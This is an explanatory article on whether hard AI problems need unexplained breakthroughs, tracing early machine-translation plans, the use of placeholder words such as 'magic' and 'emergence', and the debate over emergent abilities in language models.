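# Do hard AI problems need an unexplained breakthrough? "Magic" as a placeholder and engineering progress in AI

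## What does it mean to say that an AI problem needs a breakthrough?

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have disagreed about how to solve the field's hard problems. Some expect published techniques to be enough, given time, money and bigger computers. Others say that certain problems "need a breakthrough", meaning that solving them requires an idea nobody has had yet.

The word "magic" appeared in arguments about AI as early as September 1960, when Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program improved by playing, wrote in *Science* that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the passage. Samuel was answering the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), who had published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences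 of Automation* in the same journal that May.

Wiener and Samuel were arguing about whether machines are dangerous. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, Wiener thought that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together, so machines would come to outwit their owners as they improved. Samuel replied that a machine has no will, that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He added that a machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed.

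Samuel was right that computers don't work by magic, because every step a computer takes is arithmetic that an engineer could check by hand. His remark about instruction is less certain, and his own checkers program had already cast doubt on it. He gave the program the rules of the game and a way of learning, and it learned to play better than he did. A person can supply everything that goes into a machine and still be unable to do, or to explain, what the machine then does.

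### Three claims behind one word

Saying that a problem needs a breakthrough may mean that a plan for solving it contains a step nobody knows how to carry out. The planner can state the step's inputs and required outputs, but not the procedure that connects them. Careful planners mark such a step with a placeholder, a word that stands in for the missing explanation, and some, like the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, openly use "magic". The gap exists in a particular plan at a particular time, and a year of ordinary work may fill it.

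A much stronger claim is that the field lacks a concept. On this view, the problem needs a conceptual breakthrough because no enlargement or recombination of the techniques in use at the time will solve it without a new idea. Nobody can observe a missing concept directly, so people infer it from repeated failure or argue for it from the nature of the problem. One success with known methods is enough to refute the claim.

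Or the speaker may mean that a method already works but nobody has a theory of how. A customer can use the method without waiting for that theory, but might need it to know when the method will fail.

Programmers' slang blurs these distinctions. The Jargon File, a glossary of that slang, has an entry for *magic* with one sense for whatever is "as yet unexplained, or too complicated to explain" and another for things that work although no one fully understands why. One of its examples is a routine that "magically" computes the parity of a byte (whether it holds an odd or even number of ones) in three instructions, though whoever wrote the routine presumably understood it. Samuel, by contrast, used "magic" to mean a supernatural agency, which nobody in the dispute believed in.

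### A translation plan from 1964

Machine translation is a good example of how some of the claims can be true while others are false, because its early researchers wrote detailed plans and sixty years of results have followed.

The simplest early plan for machine translation was to have a computer look up each word in a dictionary and print an equivalent. Computers of the time could do every step, but Yngve (1964) called the results "extremely disappointing" in *Implications of Mechanical Translation Research*. So a plan can fail even when we know how to do every step. Researchers then added clues from neighboring words and simple rules for reordering, which helped considerably, but the output was still far from satisfactory.

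Victor Yngve's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a more ambitious scheme that used grammar. It translated German into English roughly as follows.

| Step | What the program had to do | State of knowledge in 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the text | Read German from punched cards or tape | Known; a keyboard operator prepared the cards |
| Analyze the sentence | Find each word's part of speech and group the words into phrases and clauses, using a stored German grammar | Known in kind; a full grammar would take linguists many more years |
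| Change the structure | Turn the description of the German sentence into the description of an English one, using transfer rules | Partly known; rules existed for some cases |
| Build the English sentence | Apply a stored English grammar | Known in kind, with parts of good style now looking possible too |
| Choose the meaning | Pick the right sense wherever grammar leaves several open | Unknown |

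The problems in the middle rows needed labor. Arnold Satterthwait, one of Yngve's colleagues, had a working program that translated Arabic sentences from a small vocabulary. It could not yet turn "The town pleases the boy" into the more natural "The boy likes the town", which requires swapping the subject and object. The group knew how to do this but had not got round to programming it.

Yngve's diagram of the scheme had no box for the last row. He had assumed that the transfer rules would help carry the approximate meaning across, and he admitted that the group's expectations had almost reversed. They had begun by hoping to convey meaning and despairing of grammar and style. By 1964 grammar and style looked tractable, and meaning had become what Yngve named the semantic barrier. He held that a machine would translate adequately only when it could "understand" the text, but he had no procedure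 for making it do so. He insisted on the word "understand" and explained it by the knowledge that speakers assume in their listeners, which lets one word to a spouse convey what would take several paragraphs to a stranger.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) that nobody would ever build a machine that translated well without human help. His example was a child who looks for his toy box and at last finds it: "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel argued that English readers know at once that this pen is a playpen because they know the usual sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens, and that no dictionary or program held that knowledge. When colleagues asked why one could not simply add it, he answered that this would require a universal encyclopedia, an idea he thought "utterly chimerical".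 People know indefinitely many facts, since anyone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. They infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer the right ones at the right moment.

Bar-Hillel showed convincingly that the step was unfilled in 1960. He also claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could fill it. That claim covers all future methods, but his only evidence was that he and his colleagues could not imagine such a program.

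*Language and Machines* (1966) shows the gap with four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. The report came from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which US agencies had set up to judge the field. The Russian article lists wheat, pea, *luk* and pine seeds. *Luk* means both "onion" and "bow". Two systems printed "onion/bow", leaving the choice to the reader, and the other two printed the Russian word.

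### Networks, training and scale

A neural network eventually chose the onion. It is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The translation networks of 2017 had up to a few hundred million parameters, and the largest models now have hundreds of billions or more. The network takes in text as lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them in many successive layers with a simple nonlinear function between layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text.

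Training sets the network's parameters. A program gives the network a passage with a known continuation and computes an error called the loss, which is $-\log p$ if the network gave the correct continuation probability $p$. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter $\theta$ would raise or lower the loss $L$, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. It repeats this over enormous numbers of examples, without anyone writing rules about particular things such as pens.

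Developers of current language models begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

Most of these models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. In an operation called attention, a transformer updates each word's list of numbers with a weighted mixture of the other words' lists, using weights it computes itself. It processes all the words of a training passage at once, which suits chips that do many multiplications in parallel, so developers can build very large transformers. Scaling means giving a model more parameters, data and compute (the amount of calculation spent on it) while keeping the method largely the same.

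### What filled the gaps

Linguists never finished the grammars that Yngve's plan called for, and the leading systems now work without them. A single network trained on text does the work of the analyzer, structure changer and synthesizer.

That took new ideas, though working from text statistics was an old proposal. Bar-Hillel's survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), to which the *Demonstration* was an appendix, has a section against overestimating it. But nobody in 1960 had a practical way to train a network of many layers. Backpropagation, the efficient method for computing all those small adjustments, spread only in the 1980s, and attention came from researchers working on translation in 2014. A larger version of any 1960 program would still have lacked both, so in this case the field had been missing concepts.

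The encyclopedia of world knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought machine translation would need came mostly from data and compute, without anyone compiling it. A model that learns to predict the next word across a large part of the world's writing also learns a great deal about which things fit inside which, because that improves its predictions. Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum prompted much of the research on machine translation, had suggested that enough surrounding words would always settle what an ambiguous word means. Bar-Hillel objected that this holds only for an intelligent reader who already has the relevant knowledge. The objection was sound, and pretraining answers it by training the network on a great deal of text beforehand. The contributions of scale and new ideas are hard to separate, though, because it took the new ideas to build a model that could learn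 from so much text.

John Pierce, who chaired ALPAC, came close to seeing this. In a statement accompanying the committee's findings, he warned that miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive" and that researchers would meet the real problems only once their grammars, dictionaries and text collections passed a certain size. The committee had an example in the 1954 demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University, whose output on a few selected sentences reads better than the output of systems from ten years later on a real article.

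The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has professional annotators score human translations alongside machine ones, which shows how well machines now translate. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human version reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, on texts the organizers had tried to make hard. In the earlier WMT campaigns reanalyzed in *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 and in none of three in 2024. The human translations were commissioned, and annotators marked errors in anywhere from 19 to 87 percent of their segments, so the machines are beating ordinary professional work and not necessarily the best translators. Machines still make mistakes with non-standard input, specialist terms and grammatical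 gender in some languages. Bar-Hillel insisted that machine output would always need a human editor, but for its 2026 round WMT (2026) planned to make its reference translations, where it had any, from machine output that was either edited by people or selected and reviewed by software.

How a network settles on the playpen meaning of "pen" remains unexplained. Engineers can describe the training procedure in full and read every parameter, but whether anything inside the network corresponds to Bar-Hillel's comparison of sizes is a separate research question. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which studies the insides of such models, writes that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Yngve's condition that the machine must understand has become hard to apply for the same reason. Machines now produce the translations, but people still argue about whether this counts as understanding.

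### Forecasts, budgets and judgments of risk

A forecast depends heavily on which kind of breakthrough is missing. Forecasters can estimate the labor a step needs and extrapolate growth in computing power, but they have no trend to extend if the step depends on a concept nobody has yet. Yngve held both views within about ten years. In *Machines for the Translation of Languages* (1955), he wrote that automatic translation "seems inevitable" and expected it soon. A decade later he told ALPAC that it would come some day, but that the field lacked basic knowledge and nobody could say how soon anyone would obtain it.

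Bar-Hillel explained how progress can mislead. Suppose a Russian sentence of twenty words has tens of thousands of possible renderings, and a program cuts these to about eighty (four words with three renderings each gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). The job looks nearly done, but Bar-Hillel expected the remainder to take many times the effort already made, with a few percent permanently out of reach. He was wrong about the few percent. But his warning about extrapolating from the easy part was fair, and it applied fairly well to the next three decades of translation research.

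Forecasts about AI can affect its funding. Bar-Hillel complained that colleagues had encouraged their sponsors to wait for full automation when a partly automatic system, with a human editor, was already within reach. ALPAC judged that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It had good evidence, since people who read raw machine output in physics were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations and scored 29 percent lower on comprehension. Pierce worried that readers would take this judgment about the near term for something broader, and he recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for basic research on computers and language. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that substantial US funding for machine translation nevertheless stopped for some twenty years, and that the public and other scientists came to believe the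 whole enterprise was hopeless. See (1964), a program director at the National Science Foundation, had taken a more hopeful view two years before the ALPAC report, writing that researchers had not yet probed the limit of what machines could translate.

The same disagreement now concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and far more money depends on the answer than ALPAC had to consider. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AGI may need one or two big innovations, in a remark collected in *AGI, ASI, A\*I* on John D. Cook's blog. Others expect present methods to be enough.

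Beliefs about what machines cannot do also affect how dangerous they seem. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, revisited a 1952 paper in which Wiener saw no great harm in computers. Samuel attributed this partly to Wiener's belief that computers would always be severely limited because they were much cruder than the brain, and remarked that Wiener had mistaken the difficult for the impossible. By 1960 Wiener was alarmed. Samuel, who had better judged what computers would do, still thought in 1981 that Wiener's fears were largely unjustified.

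## When does a word such as "magic" or "emergence" only mark a gap?

Victor Yngve could see the gap in his translation plan because his diagram had no box for choosing between meanings. If he had added a box labeled "understand", the plan would have looked finished, and a reader might have thought a programmer could build it. Since the 1970s, several people in AI and philosophy have worked out ways to tell whether a word in a theory explains something or only covers a gap.

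### A conversation about a Rubik's Cube

In his essay *Say Not "Complexity"*, on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains how he came to use "magic". He asked Marcello, with whom he later spent a year working on AI theory, how an AI might work out for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Programming in the solution would be trivial, but it is difficult for the AI to invent the idea of a macro, a sequence of turns that moves a few pieces and puts everything else back. Marcello began to answer that the AI would need complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another. Yudkowsky told him not to say "complexity", because it "doesn't concentrate your probability mass". Marcello compared the word to "emergence" and said that he now had to think about how the thing might actually happen.

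The two of them then agreed to say "magic" whenever they met something they didn't understand, which was often, as in "X magically does Y". Yudkowsky prefers the word to "complexity" or "emergence" because nobody mistakes it for an explanation, whereas the other two create "an illusion of understanding". He objects to those words only when people use them to skip a step without noticing. Complexity, for example, also has exact mathematical definitions, such as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

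Yudkowsky gives some reasons why people don't notice the skip. It happens too fast to put into words. Academics also get more credit for a model that looks complete and includes some "emergent phenomena" than for one in which they label a part to admit they have no idea how it works. The founder of an AI startup has even more to lose by admitting this. Yudkowsky concedes that honesty has a drawback, because all the parts a researcher can explain may turn out to be the unimportant ones. He supports these claims only with his own experience of arguments about AI, but anyone can check his test with arithmetic.

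### Concentrating probability

Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. Based on her theory, Ada gives outcome 3 a probability of 0.8 and each of the other nine about 0.022. Ben says that the result will "emerge", and when Ada presses him for probabilities, he gives every outcome 0.1.

If outcome 3 occurs, Ada gave it eight times the probability that Ben did. Bayes' rule tells an onlooker to multiply the odds between them by that ratio:

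$$\frac{P(\text{Ada}\mid 3)}{P(\text{Ben}\mid 3)}=\frac{0.8}{0.1}\times\frac{P(\text{Ada})}{P(\text{Ben})}$$

An onlooker who started at even odds should now favor Ada's account by 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 percent. A second outcome 3 would raise the odds to 64 to 1.

Ada takes a risk to get this advantage. Probabilities must add up to one, so she can raise the probability of outcome 3 only by lowering the probabilities of the others. If any other outcome occurs, the odds move toward Ben by a factor of 4.5. Over many trials, the odds move toward Ada by an average factor of about 3.9 per trial if her theory is right, and toward Ben by about 3.1 if the ten outcomes are equally likely.

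Ben's word predicts the outcome no better than "I have no idea." Someone who says that would also give each outcome a probability of 0.1, so the ratio between that person and Ben is 1 to 1 whatever happens. Developers of language models score them in the same way, using the training loss $-\log p$, which is 0.22 for Ada's successful forecast and 2.30 for Ben's.

A spread-out forecast can still be a real theory. A gambler who believes a ten-sided die is fair also gives each face a probability of 0.1, but she expects about ten 3s in a hundred throws and would change her mind if she saw eighty. Ben could say the 3s had emerged in either case.

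For the cube, someone might propose that the AI tries short sequences of turns and stores any that disturb only a few pieces as macros. That explanation may be wrong, but unlike "complexity", it predicts that the AI will find short macros before long ones and do badly on a puzzle that has no short macros.

### Formulas that predict without explaining

A theory can concentrate probability on a few outcomes without explaining them. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for the colors of light that hydrogen gives off, $\lambda = 3645.6\,n^2/(n^2-4)$, with the wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter). Setting $n=3$ gives 6562, the red line of hydrogen, and $n=4$ gives 4861, the blue-green one. These predictions are precise, but Balmer didn't know why hydrogen followed the formula, and physicists learned why only in 1913, when Niels Bohr published his model of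 the atom.

*When mechanistic models explain* uses Balmer's formula as one of its examples. In it, Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, argues that a model explains a phenomenon when it describes the parts and activities that actually produce that phenomenon. His main case is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse in the squid. Scientists can derive a great many electrical features of nerve cells from its equations, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the impulse. Biologists gradually turned the model into an explanation as they discovered the underlying machinery. Craver thinks the difference matters in practice because someone who knows the mechanism can work out when a regularity will fail, while someone who has only the formula has to wait and see.

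Most theories fall somewhere in between, and Craver calls an incomplete one a mechanism sketch. A sketch may mark its gaps with black boxes or question marks, or cover them with what he calls filler terms, such as "activate", "encode", "process" and "represent". A filler term does no harm as long as everyone remembers that it is a placeholder for future work, or can replace it with something known. When biologists say that DNA "codes" for a protein, they can explain that each group of three chemical letters specifies one building block of the protein or marks where to stop. But if "encode" means "does something, we know not what", and people forget this, Craver says they have only an "illusion of understanding", a phrase Yudkowsky also uses for this mistake.

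### Names that flatter a program

Programmers are especially prone to the mistake because they can give a piece of code any name and the machine will run it the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, published in April 1976 according to the magazine Dr. Dobb's, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about what he called wishful mnemonics. In a passage quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is, "until proven innocent", begging the question, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised the researcher to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

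Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* reprints another of McDermott's examples. Some AI programs of the time stored knowledge as labeled links. For example, an IS-A link might connect HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the program now records that happiness is a G1073. It works exactly as before because it never contained anything about states of mind. English-speaking readers supplied that meaning when they read the label.

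Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, found the same habit in the names of tests. Researchers had given benchmarks names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and when a program beat the human score, the press reported that machines understood language better than people. But the tests covered only narrow versions of the skill, and programs could often pass them by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions. A high score was therefore poor evidence of understanding at the time, though language models have improved greatly since 2021 and can now do much more than those benchmarks measured.

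A more recent version of the complaint concerns words with two meanings. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coined the term "glosslighting" for using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, so that the public hears the familiar meaning and the speaker can retreat to the technical one when challenged. One of their examples is chain of thought, the method of having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper that popularized the method has "Elicits Reasoning" in its title but leaves open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni don't claim that such researchers intend to deceive anyone, but argue that the ambiguity attracts money and attention whether or not they do.

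Their objection to "introspection" is weaker, though. Some researchers define the word by an experiment, in which a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact that a stronger model cannot recover, even with access to the first model's training data. The name suggests more than the experiment shows, but the experiment would still measure something if the ability were called G0034, so the term passes McDermott's renaming test, which the STATE-OF-MIND link failed.

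### Borrowed intelligence

Renaming everything G0034 would make research very hard, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people who study minds need the suggestive words. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett wrote that a theorist who calls some event in the brain a signal or a command takes out "a loan of intelligence". A signal is useless unless something can read it, so the theorist has assumed an intelligent reader. Somewhere in such a theory, Dennett wrote, "a little man is concealed". The theorist repays the loan by finding a mechanism that does the reader's work without needing any intelligence.

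A theory that assumes intelligence without explaining it can still make excellent predictions. Dennett predicted that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. This prediction is as precise as Ada's, but it doesn't explain how mathematicians' brains work. It would hold just as well for Martians who could do arithmetic and wanted to answer correctly. Similarly, people playing against chess computers in 1971 could best predict the computer's move by asking what a good player would do.

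The psychologist B. F. Skinner and the philosopher W. V. Quine wanted a science of behavior with no such borrowing. Skinner suspected that talk of beliefs and desires could fit any data, which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about "complexity". Dennett replied that Skinner was borrowing without admitting it. Suppose someone trains a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only those movements, it would take four steps and jab its nose into the air. Everyone expects it to take a fifth step, because they assume it wants food and believes the bar will provide it.

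Dennett therefore recommended first assuming an ability and then looking for mechanisms that explain it. He thought that AI research already worked this way. A chess programmer starts from a goal such as "consider the right moves" and ends with a procedure that requires no understanding of what a right move is. For example, the program might try each legal move, work out the replies several turns ahead and count the pieces left on the board.

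### The gene as a productive placeholder

Scientists often name a thing before they know what it is, so Yudkowsky and McDermott might seem to rule out some of the best ideas in science, such as the gene. Gregor Mendel crossed round and wrinkled peas, and in the second generation he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. He explained this by supposing that each plant carries two copies of a hereditary factor and passes on one of them at random, and that one "round" copy is enough to make the seed round. He didn't know what a factor was made of. Wilhelm Johannsen, who coined the word "gene" in 1909, wanted it to be free of any hypothesis about that. As late as 1934, Thomas Hunt Morgan said in his Nobel lecture that geneticists didn't agree on whether genes were real or fictitious, and that the answer made no difference to their experiments.

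By then the concept of a gene was already far more useful than "complexity" was to Marcello, because breeders could detect a gene. To find out whether a round pea plant carries a hidden "wrinkled" copy, a breeder crosses it with a wrinkled plant. About half of the seeds come out wrinkled if the round plant carries the copy, and none do otherwise.

Experiments also limited what a gene could be. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant, a student of Morgan's, measured how often pairs of traits in fruit flies separated from one generation to the next, and treated the frequency as a distance. If genes A and B separate in 5 percent of offspring, and B and C in 3 percent, then A and C should separate in roughly 8 percent or 2 percent, depending on which gene is in the middle. His measurements fitted this pattern, so genes had to lie in a line. They also had to copy themselves very accurately, with occasional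 errors that were copied in turn. These constraints ruled out most substances and arrangements anybody could propose.

People were also working on the problem. In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed that purified DNA from one strain of bacteria could permanently change another strain. In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick published a structure for DNA that immediately suggested how it might be copied.

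The opposite case is the doctor in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Dennett mentions him as the standard example of an empty explanation. But the phrase isn't completely empty, because it places the cause in the drug and not in the patient's expectations. Friedrich Sertürner, a German pharmacist, pursued that idea in the early 1800s by separating opium into its components and testing them on dogs, and he found morphine. He and the doctor started with the same placeholder, "something in opium that causes sleep", but only Sertürner had a way to detect the substance and a procedure for narrowing down what it was.

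A placeholder is useful when researchers can tell whether the thing it stands for is present, when what they know about it excludes most candidates, and when somebody is trying to fill the gap. The word "magic" alone meets none of these conditions. Yudkowsky wanted people to use it only as a reminder that the work remains to be done.

### Emergent abilities in language models

Wei, Tay and colleagues brought "emergence" back into AI research in 2022 with a proper definition. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They compared families of models by training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). On many tasks, the smaller models did no better than guessing, but scores rose steeply above a certain size. In the table, GPT-3 is an OpenAI model, and LaMDA and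 PaLM are Google models.

| Ability | Model | Training compute where it appeared (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Gaining from chain of thought on math word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

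The last task, called Word in Context, is a relative of Bar-Hillel's problem with the pen. GPT-3 failed it at every size. Its developers suspected the design and suggested that the task might need a model that reads text in both directions, or a different training objective. Google then trained PaLM, which has the same general left-to-right design, with about eight times as much compute as the largest GPT-3, and PaLM beat chance. The OpenAI researchers had reasonable grounds for thinking an idea was missing, but scaling up the same general design was enough.

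By the tests above, "emergent" names something real, because researchers can detect an emergent ability by plotting scores against size. But the definition doesn't help predict the next one. Wei and colleagues wrote that emergent abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, so someone who expects an ability to emerge has no reason to think it more likely to appear at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²⁷ or not at all. They also wrote that there were "currently few compelling explanations", so in Craver's terms they had an acknowledged filler term. The mistake Yudkowsky had in mind would be to say that a model can add *because* of emergence.

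"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" suggests some explanations that might fill the gap left by the word "emergence." A task with many sequential steps may need a network with many layers. Questions about facts may need enough parameters to store the facts. The way researchers score answers may also hide gradual improvement.

### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) develops the point about scoring into a general explanation. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, such as a digit or part of a word), and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability $p^{10}$. If $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of a perfect answer goes from 0.1 percent to 2.8 percent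 to 35 percent, and at 0.99 it reaches 90 percent. A researcher who counts only perfect answers therefore sees almost nothing and then a sudden rise, even though the share of correct tokens climbs smoothly.

Cutoffs have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a simple version in which a hidden score grows with the model's scale $s$ as $z_s = a\log s + b$, and a benchmark reports success only when the score is above a threshold $\tau$. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at the scale $s^* = e^{(\tau-b)/a}$, though nothing has jumped inside the model. For example, if the score is 0.35 at 10²² operations and rises by 0.1 with each tenfold increase, it reaches a threshold of 0.5 at about 3 × 10²³.

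Unlike the word "emergent" alone, this explanation gives forecasters a basis for a testable prediction. If they can measure the smooth quantity in small models, they can estimate where the jump will come.

There is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring accounts for some of the jumps. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence a model got right, the sudden ability to add became a gradual one, as Quanta Magazine describes. Wei and colleagues had found that on six of their tasks the loss improved in small models while the scores were still flat. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on a Korean reasoning benchmark, where scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and then rose sharply. The paper fitted a straight-line trend to the weaker models and used it to predict how the five best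 would do on each step. The trend was accurate for every intermediate step and failed only on the last, which in one part of the test was a simple division. The paper suggests that errors from the earlier steps accumulate there. This has not been confirmed, but it could be tested by splitting the tasks into smaller steps, which should make the jump disappear.

In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Schaeffer went further and overstated the case by saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

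Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that abilities also emerge on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer for errors to accumulate in. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) scored versions of models saved during training on two such tests, using three measures: the number of correct answers, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. A model that gives four options 0.25 each gets a Brier score of 0.75, and one that gives the right option 0.7 and the others 0.1 each gets 0.12, so the score changes smoothly as the model becomes more confident. All three measures improved abruptly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and Du and colleagues proposed defining emergent abilities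 by that loss instead of by model size. Their result is strong but not conclusive evidence that the metric is not the whole explanation, because the probability of the right option is an S-shaped function of the scores the network computes, so some steepness would appear even if the network improved steadily.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) provides a cleaner counterexample with a task called the retrieval problem. For each level of difficulty, a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve it. One layer lets each word collect information from other words once, so a task that requires several lookups, each depending on the one before, needs several layers. Changing the metric will not let a network with too few layers do the task. The threshold has an identifiable cause, and a researcher can work out the minimum before building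 the network.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This suggests that something in the models really reorganized. The models were small, though, and such statistics are very different from the ability to do arithmetic or pass an exam.

By late 2026 neither side's strongest claim had held up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, since researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, losses on single examples and networks' internal representations during training. It leaves open which changes in behavior come from changes in mechanism. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*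 (2025) had also rejected all-or-nothing verdicts, arguing that the answer depends on the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists when the metric, the subset of questions or the prompt wording changes, and whether anyone can find a mechanism for it. Few of the abilities on the 2022 list have passed all these checks.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but climbs smoothly under a finer one. The answer depends on who needs to know. For a company that wants a model to do its accounts, the pass-or-fail score matters and the jump is real, because accounts with one wrong digit are wrong. A forecaster should track the finer metric, because it gives warning of the jump.

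### Magic without limits

Some people use "magic" in nearly the opposite way from Yudkowsky, for technology so impressive that they stop asking how it works. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's main computer science laboratory, warned against this in a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review. He cited Arthur C. Clarke's saying that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic" and imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would see it play music, take pictures and do sums, but he wouldn't know how it worked or what it couldn't do. Because prisms work forever, he might expect the phone to run forever without charging. Because it makes light without fire, he might wonder whether it could also turn lead into gold.

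Brooks thought arguments about AGI had the same defect. When he doubted that it would be dangerous, people told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be. He replied that this is not an argument, because nobody can refute a claim about a technology that nobody knows anything about. The arithmetic supports him. Someone who believes that a future machine could do anything is in Ben's position, since every possible event fits the belief.

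The remedy for using "magic" as a placeholder is to say what the machine is supposed to do. Brooks's own essay did this, and one of its examples is now outdated. He wrote that a program able to label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering questions such as whether a person can eat a Frisbee. This was true of the labeling programs of 2017, and he added that AGI research seemed mostly stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense as fifty years earlier. Ordinary chatbots now answer all of his Frisbee questions. His example was specific enough to become outdated, which is what he had asked of his opponents' claims. His logical point about unlimited claims still holds, but it applies only to people who refuse to name limits. A researcher who predicts that an AI will break into a particular kind of computer system within two years has made a claim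 that everyone can check.

### Magic as an excuse

In *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford worry about who benefits when people call deep learning magical. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who described its success as "a kind of magic" because nobody could say why it worked, and they note that other researchers have compared the field to alchemy. They use the term "enchanted determinism" for the combination of such talk with claims of great accuracy, where people present a system as beyond anyone's understanding yet able to detect the truth about a person's identity or character. A company can then take credit for the system's accuracy and, if something goes wrong, claim that nobody could have known.

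Campolo and Crawford discuss the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A reporter called one of its moves beautiful and wrote of machines having "moments of genius". Campolo and Crawford answer that the program was doing mathematical optimization. They're right about that, but part of the explanation they offer in place of enchantment is wrong. They describe the program as analyzing every possible move, which no computer could do in Go. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out a few promising moves and examined those.

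Their other main case, a more serious one, is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford trained a program on dating-site photographs to tell whether a person was gay. It was right 81 percent of the time for men and 71 percent for women, while human judges managed 61 and 54 percent. Wang and Kosinski couldn't say what the program was using. They suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive, and mentioned a disputed theory about hormones before birth. Campolo and Crawford object that the study gave accuracy figures in place of a causal explanation, though it could endanger people in countries where homosexuality is illegal.

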